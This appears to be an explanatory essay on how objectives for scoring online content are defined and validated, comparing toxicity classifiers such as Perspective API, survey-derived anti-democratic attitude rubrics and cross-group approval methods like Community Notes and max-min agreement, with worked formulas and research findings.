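# Defining AI objectives for content: toxicity and cross-group approval versus borrowed attitude scales

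## Scoring a post and measuring a person's attitudes

Social media feeds, comment filters and the training of language models rely on scores that software assigns to text. A score expresses a judgement about a post as a number, for example that the post is rude or that people on both sides of a dispute approve of it. The system then shows, hides or rewards text according to that number. An objective is a quantity that engineers build or train a system to raise or lower, and somebody has to decide what it measures.

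One way to define an AI objective for content is to start from the content itself. Toxicity classifiers estimate how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Community Notes, the feature on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach explanatory notes to posts, displays a note publicly only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023, *Bridging Systems*). Toxicity and this kind of cross-group approval are content-native constructs, meaning that people defined them from the start as properties of a text or of the ratings it receives. The other way is to take an attitude scale, a set of survey questions that social scientists developed to measure what a person thinks, and rewrite it as rules for rating posts. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) does this with a survey of anti-democratic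 attitudes and calls the result a societal objective function.

### Why every text needs a number

A feed ranker has far more posts to choose from than a user has time to read. Ovadya and Thorburn describe it as filling a limited number of slots. The platform gives each candidate post several scores, combines them into one and fills the slots with the highest-scoring posts. A moderation filter can work with a single score and a threshold above which it hides a comment or passes it to a human moderator.

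Developers of language models use scores to remove low-scoring text from training data, to grade what the finished model writes, and, in reinforcement learning, to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, a free toxicity classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. Researchers used it to filter training text in 29 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61. When the same classifier filters the training text and evaluates the model, its mistakes are hard to catch because the test contains the same errors as the filter.

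By default, feeds score posts by engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, comments and reshares that a post has drawn or that the platform predicts it will draw. Platforms rely on engagement mostly because it is plentiful. Users produce the data simply by using the platform, and Jia and colleagues note that no other kind of data is as abundant. Facebook once asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, but people answer few surveys and click on many posts. Engagement also serves as a proxy for user satisfaction and, ultimately, revenue. Ovadya and Thorburn note that it is often an effective guide to what people want but can reward misleading or outrageous material. Anyone who wants a feed to serve another goal needs a number that the platform can afford to produce for every post.

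### From a concept to an instrument

Political scientists have long faced a similar problem with concepts like democracy, which can't be observed directly. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels between an idea and a number. The top level is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word. Researchers narrow it to a systematized concept, which is one specific, explicitly defined meaning. They then use the definition to develop indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases, and apply these to produce scores.

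Hartmann and colleagues call the second level the construct and the third the measurement instrument. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, stress that a construct cannot be observed. Researchers infer a person's socioeconomic status, for example, from things such as income, education and occupation, and each inference rests on assumptions that could be wrong.

In *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) illustrate the scheme with text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". The evaluators narrow this to a construct by choosing particular groups and a definition, then listing the linguistic patterns that make a text demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The instrument consists of annotators, written guidelines with examples and counterexamples,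 and a rule for adding up the patterns found in each text.

Separating the levels lets people tell what they are arguing about. A reader who objects that the list leaves out slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational", is disputing the construct. A bug that drops one pattern from the sum is a fault in the instrument, and debating the meaning of "demeaning" won't uncover it. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Crowdworkers then have to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, ideas of what the concept means.

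Skipping the middle step can do harm. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The programmes were meant for people with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predicted costs instead, because costs are on record. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A model could have predicted costs perfectly and still failed to measure need. A platform runs the same risk when it treats clicks as a measure of satisfaction.

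### Measuring an attitude

An attitude scale applies this sequence to people. *Partisan Animosity and America* (2025), a Polarization Research Lab report on a weekly survey of Americans, includes an example. Democrats say whether they agree that Democratic "elected officials should sometimes consider ignoring court decisions" when Republican presidents appointed the judges. Republicans answer the same question with the parties reversed. The five possible answers range from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". At the start of 2025, about 12% of each party supported the idea. In early April, support was close to 24% among Republicans and 10% among Democrats.

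The answer to a single question is weak evidence of a person's attitudes, so a scale combines several questions. Jia and colleagues borrowed their scale from *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and many co-authors, which reports an experiment with 32,059 participants. The scale covers eight variables, each running from 0 to 100. Participants who received no treatment averaged 26.5 on support for undemocratic practices and 68.1 on partisan animosity, which is dislike of the opposing party's supporters.

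Researchers usually measure that dislike with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the two ratings indicates affective polarization, the dislike of the other party relative to one's own. Partisan animosity is narrower and concerns only the rating of the other party. American researchers have used thermometers since the 1970s, and Voelkel and colleagues cite a rise in average animosity of 21.9 percentage points between 1978 and 2016.

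Adcock and Collier treat every interpretation of a score as a falsifiable claim. Researchers validate an attitude scale by looking for evidence that people's answers reveal the attitude. They check, for example, whether the questions cover the whole attitude and whether the answers behave as theory predicts. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading the score as a measure of its construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so no scale is validated once and for all.

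The megastudy tested 25 treatments, which were short videos, articles, quizzes and similar exercises. Of these, 23 reduced partisan animosity, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. The researchers concluded from the pattern across 200 treatment effects that support for undemocratic practices and for violence is clearly distinct from animosity. The separation was not complete, since treatments that lowered animosity also tended to lower support for undemocratic candidates, but a person can evidently come to like the other party better without becoming more supportive of fair rules.

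### Consistency and accuracy

A measurement can be inconsistent as well as biased. Reliability is the extent to which measuring the same thing repeatedly gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 in a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

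When people rate texts, the more pressing question is whether two raters give the same text the same rating. Researchers often answer it with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters sort posts into "hostile" and "not hostile" and disagree on 10% of them, where chance alone would produce disagreement on 50%. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Two members of Jia and colleagues' team reached a high alpha, 0.895, when they rated 405 political Facebook posts. But the same two people had written the rating scheme, and raters who share a mistaken idea of a construct will still agree very well, so alpha can't detect that kind of error.

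For a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, researchers commonly report the F1 score, which compares its answers with labels that humans assigned. It combines precision (the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag) with recall (the share of deserving posts that the classifier flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If 100 posts in a collection are uncivil and a classifier flags 80 posts, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is about 0.67. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on tweets by members of Congress, in which its F1 against human labels for political incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. Part of the reason for the low score may be that the test used a toxicity classifier to detect incivility, which is not the same thing as toxicity. F1 treats the human labels as correct, so it cannot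 be more trustworthy than they are.

### What makes a post anti-democratic?

An attitude scale measures a person's attitudes, such as the view that officials may ignore the other party's judges. Posts don't have attitudes, so anyone who wants to turn such a scale into a score for posts first has to decide what "an anti-democratic post" means. Two invented posts show the problem.

**Post A:** "Governors from our party should ignore rulings by judges the other party appointed. It is only fair."

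**Post B:** "Those lying clowns in the other party should shut up and accept the vote count like everyone else!!!"

Post A is polite but undemocratic, and it comes very close to the survey question about court decisions. Post B is a string of insults, but its author takes the democratic position that the losers should accept an election result. One question in the Voelkel scale covers this, and its undemocratic answer is that a losing party should not accept the result.

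On the plainest reading, a post is anti-democratic if it expresses the attitude, so that someone who wrote it sincerely would give the undemocratic answer in the survey. Post A is anti-democratic by this definition and Post B is not, although Post B does express partisan animosity. A careful reader can usually decide this from the text, but irony and quotation can make it harder.

On a different reading, a post is anti-democratic if it would promote the attitude in those who see it. This is a prediction that depends on the audience. Post A might persuade supporters of the governor's party and make everyone else more protective of the courts. Jia and colleagues chose this reading explicitly. They explain that the original survey evaluates people, so they rated each post by how far it "would promote" an attitude in the audience. Yet for partisan animosity, their raters looked for partisan name-calling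 and for emotion or exaggeration, which are visible features of the text. This is a sensible shortcut if hostile language makes readers hostile, but testing that requires evidence beyond the ratings.

The most demanding reading requires measuring the post's effect. Researchers would show the post to a random group of people, withhold it from another, and compare the two groups' survey answers. Nobody can do this for every post on a platform, and Ovadya and Thorburn expect that most scores meant to reduce division will stay heuristic for that reason. They mention an easier approximation that Jonathan Stray proposed. The platform would put a feeling thermometer in the feed from time to time and link the answers to the posts the user has just seen.

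These readings can conflict. In one of the megastudy's treatments, participants watched a video of unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, saw scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and then answered questions about how they could protect democracy. This treatment was among the strongest at reducing support for undemocratic practices, but a rater told to look for political violence would have found a lot of it in the footage.

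Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context, and they warn against naively applying tests designed for humans to AI systems. Their warning is about testing the systems themselves, but it seems to apply at least as strongly when researchers score a post using a survey designed for a person to answer.

### Where the two approaches overlap

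Content-native constructs also depend on the reader. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably make others leave the conversation. The last part is a prediction about an audience, much like "would promote". Hartmann and colleagues doubt that this prediction holds in general. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from feeds reduced the time people spent there, and an observational study in which toxic conversations on Twitter had larger reply trees. Neither finding rules out that particular people left because of particular comments, but together they suggest that the same comment drives some readers away and attracts others. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the definition treats a reader-dependent effect as a property of the text. Post B, for example, could easily repel the people it insults and entertain its author's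 friends.

Cross-group approval depends even more obviously on people, because the score comes from their ratings. An unchanged text can pass with one pool of raters and fail with another. The score also depends on which disagreements count. Ovadya and Thorburn describe distinguishing deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing, as an open problem. If all the librarians and anglers who approved of Post A belonged to the governor's party, their approval would be little evidence of agreement across political divides.

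A borrowed scale rewritten as a rubric, a set of written rules for rating a post, looks much like a toxicity classifier. In both cases a person or a model reads a text and returns a number. The two methods differ in where the definition came from, and the borrowed scale comes with evidence that researchers collected from people answering questions about themselves.

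## Toxicity scores learned from raters

Perspective API takes text from a website or a researcher's program and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. (An API is an interface through which programs exchange data.) The score comes from a model that learned to imitate the judgements of paid raters, so its meaning depends on what Jigsaw asked those raters and how it used their answers.

### From Wikipedia to 500 million requests a day

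*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's developers and women whom Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, had tried to silence. The developers concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. They cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. This history explains why their definition of toxicity mentions people leaving a discussion.

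The method came from work on Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) paid crowdworkers to label personal attacks in 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then trained a classifier to label the rest of the 63 million comments. Jigsaw, where Thain and Dixon worked, launched Perspective in 2017. By February 2021 the service was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021), and publishers such as the New York Times had built it into their comment systems.

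Researchers also adopted Perspective. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 50 used it to measure the toxicity of online discussions, and 83 tested it as a baseline for detecting toxicity or hate speech. Most of the others used it to filter or grade language models.

### The question put to raters

Wulczyn and colleagues asked raters, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They chose this question after trying several wordings on 1,000 comments, because it produced the most agreement. Comparing agreement is a sensible way to find a reliable question, but it can't show that raters understand "personal attack" as Wikipedia's editors do. The researchers admit that they knew little about their 4,053 raters and that the raters' idea of an attack might differ from the Wikipedia community's.

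Only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, too few to train a classifier well. The team therefore added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those comments were attacks.

For Perspective, Jigsaw asked raters the broader question of how toxic a comment was. Rieder and Skop report that raters placed each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", using a definition and eight examples. The raters also marked whether the comment was obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity. At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation it came from. Jigsaw first tested the raters on comments for which it had already chosen the correct answers. This kind of test removes careless raters, but it may also remove people who sincerely disagree with Jigsaw.

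### From ten answers to one label

If seven out of ten raters call a comment an attack, a majority label records it as an attack, just as if all ten had agreed, while a proportional label records 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues trained models on each kind of label, and the proportional labels worked better, even for predicting the majority's decision. For the best type of model, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the share of raters who saw an attack rose from 0.59 with majority labels to 0.68 with proportional ones.

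The classifier learns by making a prediction for each labelled comment and adjusting itself to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. With two possible answers, the penalty is:

H = −[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is the label and ŷ is the model's prediction. If the label for the comment above is 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.61 and a prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.39. If the label is a majority verdict of 1, the same predictions give losses of 0.36 and 0.01. Majority labels therefore train the model to make confident predictions on comments that raters disagreed about.

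Raters often disagreed about the Wikipedia comments. Krippendorff's alpha for their labels was 0.45, which is in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour but far below the 0.895 that Jia and colleagues' two expert raters reached. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore compared the classifier with people, and found that it predicted the combined verdict of ten raters better than a group of three other raters could.

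To turn scores into yes-or-no verdicts, the researchers chose a threshold at which the classifier produced as many false alarms as missed attacks. Precision and recall were then both 0.63. The researchers wanted to count all the attacks on Wikipedia, and the two kinds of error cancel out in that total. An accurate total doesn't help someone whose harmless comment is flagged, though, and 37% of the flagged comments were harmless by the raters' own standard.

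### The score that comes back

Jigsaw later moved to larger neural networks and more data. Hartmann and colleagues report 38 million training records, and the service covers 18 languages. The New York Times also shared 16 million comments and its moderators' decisions on them. Jigsaw used these to build separate models with scores such as "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject". These models reproduce one newspaper's editorial habits, some of which were careless. A former editor told Rieder and Skop that the moderators had rejected most comments under a single tag, "inflammatory".

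The main toxicity score is supposed to indicate how likely a reader is to see the comment as toxic. Rieder and Skop point out that it does not measure severity. A mild insult that everyone notices should score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, a 2023 paper, interprets a score of 0.6 to mean that six out of ten raters would consider the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because the scores do not track agreement among raters.

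### Posts A and B under the definition

In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave. Post B clearly meets the first condition and probably the second.

Post A is harder to classify because the definition doesn't explain "unreasonable." A rater could apply the word to the post's proposal, but one who takes it to mean discourteous will find nothing wrong with the post. On the most natural reading, Post B is toxic and Post A is not, although Post A is the undemocratic one. This isn't a malfunction, since Jigsaw never claimed that toxicity covers hostility to democracy, but a platform that hides toxic posts will probably hide few posts like A.

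The raters' instructions, however, described a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", or to make someone give up on sharing their view. Hartmann and colleagues object that this replaces the "and" in the published definition with an "or". The instructions count a rude joke that drives nobody away as toxic, and also a courteous comment that makes people give up, though neither meets the published definition. A rater who imagined the other party's supporters despairing of the conversation could mark Post A as toxic and still be following the instructions. The model learned from labels of this kind, so the published definition doesn't describe exactly what it learned.

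### Vague parts and missing context

Perspective also returns scores for more specific attributes, including insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw describes each attribute in a single sentence, without explaining where one ends and another begins, how they relate to toxicity as a whole, or whether the list is complete. Post B is plainly an insult, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it is also an identity attack, because that depends on whether supporting a party counts as an identity.

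Another objection is that the model receives only the text, without information about the speaker, the target or the earlier messages. Someone who quotes Post B to condemn it submits much the same words as its author did. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective or similar classifiers treated replies to hate speech as hateful and flagged slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Such classifiers also tend to miss hatred that readers recognise only from background knowledge.

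Without context, a model has to rely on words, and some words appear mostly in abusive text. Early versions of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because "gay" occurred so often in abusive training comments. Jigsaw found this problem itself and published it. According to Rieder and Skop, the developers fixed it by listing 51 identity terms and adding Wikipedia articles that contained them to the training data as non-toxic examples. This worked only for the listed terms, and someone had to decide which terms to include.

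Other disparities remained. Perspective flags African-American English disproportionately, and it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that it scores German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages, and the finding held across translations. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders can measure such gaps but can't explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were.

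### How far raters disagree

Learning toxicity scores from raters assumes that raters share a judgement the model can learn. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 Americans to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. Participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, for example on whether a comment was toxic or whether they would be comfortable seeing it on any platform. This figure overstates disagreement about ordinary comments because the researchers deliberately included more of the comments that had divided raters in a pilot study.

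The differences were partly systematic. With other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. People who had been harassed themselves were also more likely to rate comments as toxic, whereas those who regularly saw others harassed were less likely to, perhaps because they had become used to it. Even when everyone agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult. Disagreement among raters is therefore a problem for Perspective's separate attributes as well as for its main score.

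Participants also meant different things by "toxic". In a pilot survey that asked what makes a comment toxic, about 60% of respondents mentioned insulting or demeaning language, a third attacks on identity, about a fifth profanity, and roughly a tenth unconstructive or off-topic comments.

When Perspective rated a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Kumar and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each demographic group, which improved accuracy by 22%, and one for each person, which improved it by 86% on average. This suggests that recruiting raters from more groups would help, but that a lot of the disagreement is between individuals in the same group.

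More recently, Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) re-rated 1,983 posts from one of Jigsaw's public competitions and published each rater's label separately. They found that five ratings per post were enough to capture meaningful disagreement and help distinguish it from mistakes. A study by Jigsaw's team, included in Perspective API's research list, found that raters' identities had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity.

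The way researchers combine raters' answers can change how contagious toxicity appears in online conversations. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, examined 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. When a majority of each comment's raters decided whether it was toxic, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. When one randomly chosen rater decided, the ratio for the same comments was 1.63.

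### Measuring something other than toxicity

Many researchers used toxicity as a stand-in for what they wanted to study. Some used the identity-attack score as a proxy for hate speech and acknowledged that the two differ. Hartmann and colleagues are more critical of papers on hate speech or political incivility that report toxicity scores without mentioning the difference. Toxicity scores are an imperfect measure of hate speech because a rude comment may not attack a protected group, and hateful comments can be politely worded.

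Such substitutions often work poorly. For the congressional tweets in the previous section, F1 was at most 0.33. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had already compared Perspective with manual ratings of civility in American news and judged it inadequate for the purpose. Another study that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level.

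If a benchmark's labels come from the same rating scheme as Perspective's training data, a high score shows that the model has learned the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity.

### The case for Perspective

Perspective was free and scored unprocessed text in about a tenth of a second. So many people used it that they could compare their results, at least until Jigsaw retrained the model without clearly announcing it. The alternatives were often worse. On a dataset representing one day of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective was very poor at detecting hate speech but still better than the academic models built for that task. Tonneau also co-wrote Hartmann and colleagues' critique of Perspective.

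By contrast, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) report training an open model that outperforms Perspective on the test set of Civil Comments, the collection of news comments that Yue and Vance also used. But the raters of that collection answered the same four-level toxicity question, so the result shows that an outside team can learn Jigsaw's construct better than Jigsaw did. It is not a reason to prefer the new model for detecting hate speech or incivility.

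Jigsaw also advised against some of the uses that attracted criticism. It discouraged using scores to judge a person's character, and it discouraged fully automated moderation because models always make mistakes. One of its tools sorts comments by score so that human moderators can review similar ones together. Moderators who can read the thread can make up for much of the context that the model lacks, but researchers who run millions of tweets through the API usually can't.

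Jigsaw published far more about its system than its commercial competitors did. Hartmann and colleagues concede that this partly explains why so many of the system's faults are known.

### What replaces it

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone product of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can at least compare new instruments with the old one.

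The closest substitute for Perspective is Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it measures toxicity as Jigsaw defined it. On the tweets in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, a 2024 paper, its scores correlate with Perspective's at 0.85. Its developers warn that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service scores text in thirteen fixed categories, and the highest of these scores correlates with Perspective's at 0.72 on the same tweets. OpenAI can change the model behind the service without changing its name, so users depend on the company much as they depended on Jigsaw.

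Large language models let users write their own definition of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two openly available models for screening text, accept a written policy along with the text. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a company representative recommends a language-model tool that each community can adapt to its own needs. Motte used Perspective as his main measure in a study of tweets by members of the US Congress from 2017 to 2022. He also gave a language model his own definition of toxicity for politics, which excludes respectful criticism. That definition removes an ambiguity that matters a great deal in political debate, but a vague prompt would leave the construct as vague as before. Hartmann and colleagues add that users rarely keep track of different versions of their prompts, which makes results hard to reproduce.

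A model given a clear definition may still apply it differently than people do. Yue and Vance gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question and definitions that the Civil Comments raters had received. By majority vote, the raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Haiku called 22% toxic. Many of Haiku's extra toxic labels depended on the word "you". Among comments that the majority considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

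This bias makes toxicity appear to rise deeper in a thread, where people say "you" more often because they are answering each other. By Haiku's labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, but by the human labels it falls by 0.12 points. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply was answering made the false rise larger. All seven language models in the study flagged "you" too readily.

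In one comparison, a version of Haiku agreed with human raters better than Google's open model Gemma did, yet Haiku's scores showed a rise in toxicity where Gemma's and the raters' showed a decline. Checking overall agreement with the raters would not have exposed this error. Yue and Vance recommend having people label a carefully chosen sample and using those labels to correct the model's estimate. In their simulations, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise. The corrected estimate still depends on the quality of the labels, and the people who supplied them had also judged each comment without seeing the conversation around it.

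## Scores based on approval across opposing groups

A toxicity classifier like Perspective learns from the share of raters who object to a comment, regardless of who those raters are. Scores based on cross-group approval also depend on who approves. Approval from four people on one side of a dispute and three on the other raises the score much more than approval from seven people who always agree with each other.

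Some papers call this quality diverse approval. It is the most common way to pursue bridging, a wider aim that Ovadya and Thorburn define as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. They stress that bridging doesn't mean making everyone believe the same things, since people can understand their opponents better and still oppose them.

### The lowest approval rate in any group

The simplest rule is max-min agreement, which ranks an item by its lowest approval rate in any group:

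score of s = the smallest a(s, G) across all groups G

Here a(s, G) is the share of people in group G who approve of item s. If 95% of one group and 40% of another approve of a statement, it scores 40%, the lower of the two shares. A second statement with 70% and 66% approval scores 66% and ranks higher, even if the first group is so large that the first statement has more supporters in total.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes using max-min agreement in 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The organisers expected more people from some sides than from others and didn't want to turn anyone away to balance the numbers. The rule suited them because a small group's approval rate counts as much as a large group's.

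Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. Nobody could vote on all of them, so software estimated the missing votes from the votes people had cast. A language model condensed the statements with the broadest support into a better-worded set, experts reviewed the result, and the participants voted again. Each final statement won at least 84% agreement on every side. But all the participants worked in peacebuilding, so the result is evidence of common ground among people already looking for it, and much weaker evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general.

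This rule requires someone to choose the groups, and each extra group can lower an item's score but never raise it. Konya and colleagues saw a risk in also dividing people by age, gender and religiosity, because a statement could win approval across the main divide and still fail on a low approval estimate for one subgroup, which might be wrong. They therefore made a second list with the Community Notes model, which needs no predefined groups, and kept statements that appeared on either list.

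The process grew out of a project in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program, which looked for policies that different groups could support and also used max-min agreement as its measure. But people on both sides might approve a policy that a chatbot should present political disputes fairly and still disagree about whether a particular answer did so. To score answers by max-min agreement, developers would need readers from each side to rate the answers directly.

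### How Community Notes infers the sides

X asks for approval from contributors "from different points of view". For Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States, Meta's *Helpful Community Notes* describes a similar standard of agreement among contributors who normally disagree.

Neither standard mentions political parties. X's software works out from past ratings which contributors tend to disagree. They can rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. It then fits a model that predicts the rating that a particular user u will give a particular note n:

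predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The symbols have the following meanings:

- μ is the global intercept, the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's intercept. It is high for people who rate most notes as helpful.
- i_n is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that remains after the model has accounted for the raters' leniency and viewpoints. X uses it as the note's score.
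- f_u and f_n are the rater's factor and the note's factor. They place raters and notes on a single line that stands for the main disagreement in the ratings, which is roughly left against right in American politics.

The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor raises the predicted rating if the two factors have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the quantity that the software minimises when it estimates these values:

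Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²)

The first term is the prediction error. The other two penalise large values (regularization), and the penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors. When either an intercept or a factor could explain the same ratings, the model therefore tends to use the factor.

Suppose only raters with a factor of +0.8 have rated a note, and their ratings are 0.4 higher than the model would otherwise predict. A note intercept of 0.4 would explain this at a penalty of 0.15 × 0.4², or 0.024. A note factor of 0.5 would explain it just as well, since 0.8 × 0.5 is also 0.4, at a penalty of only 0.0075. Combining a factor of about 0.38 with an intercept of about 0.10 gives the lowest penalty, so the note gets little credit for pleasing one side. If raters at −0.8 then like the note equally well, the intercept has to rise,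 because the factor predicts that they will dislike it.

X publishes a note when the note's intercept is high enough. The company's documentation has long given 0.40 as the basic threshold, but X also applies other checks and revises its rules. According to a public comment sent to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

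### Two notes and a lopsided crowd

An example shows how the intercept differs from an average. Suppose μ is 0.2 and every rater has an intercept of 0 and a factor of either −0.8 or +0.8. Note 1 has an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of 0.05. Note 2 has an intercept of 0.25 and a factor of 0.55. Raters on the positive side should therefore rate note 2 at 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.89.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
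|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating, positive side | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Predicted rating, negative side | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Average if 80% of raters are on the positive side | 0.674 | 0.714 |
| Average if the sides are equal | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Note intercept | 0.45 | 0.25 |

When 80% of raters are on the positive side, note 2 has the higher average rating, even though the other side finds it almost worthless. Note 1, which both sides find fairly helpful, has the higher intercept. With a threshold of 0.40, X would publish note 1 but not note 2.

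The average depends on who rates the notes. Note 2 leads only when more than 75% of the raters are on the positive side, and it falls far behind when the sides are equal. The intercept is meant to stay the same whatever the mix, provided enough people from both sides have rated the note for the model to estimate it well. Max-min agreement would also favour note 1 here, because its lower predicted rating is 0.61 and note 2's is 0.01.

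### Agreement, truth and civility

These scores are meant to measure agreement among people who usually disagree. Posts A and B would probably both score poorly. Post A calls for ignoring one party's judges, and that party's supporters would reject it. The people Post B calls lying clowns would likewise reject Post B.

However, cross-group approval doesn't measure support for democracy, civility or truth. Supporters of both existing parties might like a polite proposal to keep new parties off the ballot. People who disagree about politics may enjoy the same insult if it is aimed at someone they all dislike. Both sides can also share a mistake, and one side can reject an accurate note because it dislikes the conclusion.

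*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that new contributors to X's Community Notes can only rate notes. They gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status, lose points when they don't, and need a score of 5 before they can write notes. This rewards careful rating, but it also gives people a reason to guess what others will accept instead of reporting what they think. Some of the agreement the model finds may consist of such guesses.

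Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, argue that approval from both sides is still a good way to find corrections that work. They imagine a false claim that group A tends to believe and group B tends to doubt. A note that only A likes probably doesn't challenge the claim, and one that only B likes may well be correct but is unlikely to change minds in A. If both groups like a note, B's approval suggests that it contradicts the claim, and A's approval suggests that believers find it convincing.

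The argument works only if one group already doubts the claim. When both groups believe a falsehood, they could just as easily approve a note that repeats it. But many political falsehoods please one side and annoy the other, and in those cases the reasoning seems right to me only to the extent that approval reflects persuasion, which is an empirical question.

Peng and Grimmelmann read early studies as evidence that published notes are accurate, that users find them persuasive and that they reduce the sharing of misinformation. Chuai and colleagues also consider the accuracy of published notes well supported, citing among other work a 2024 *JAMA* paper on notes about Covid-19 vaccines. In experiments they cite, the combined ratings of fairly small, politically balanced crowds were nearly as accurate as those of professional fact-checkers. Notes that cite good sources are more likely to win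 approval from both sides, which may partly explain the link between agreement and accuracy.

Raters can find an accurate note helpful even when it doesn't correct a false claim. Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, examined a small sample of notes from the day of the 2024 US presidential election. Raters had found 24 of them helpful, but only 67% of those were on posts with a claim that a fact-checker could check. One of the three posts that attracted the most notes was a picture of a dog, posted by JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president.

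### Most notes never appear

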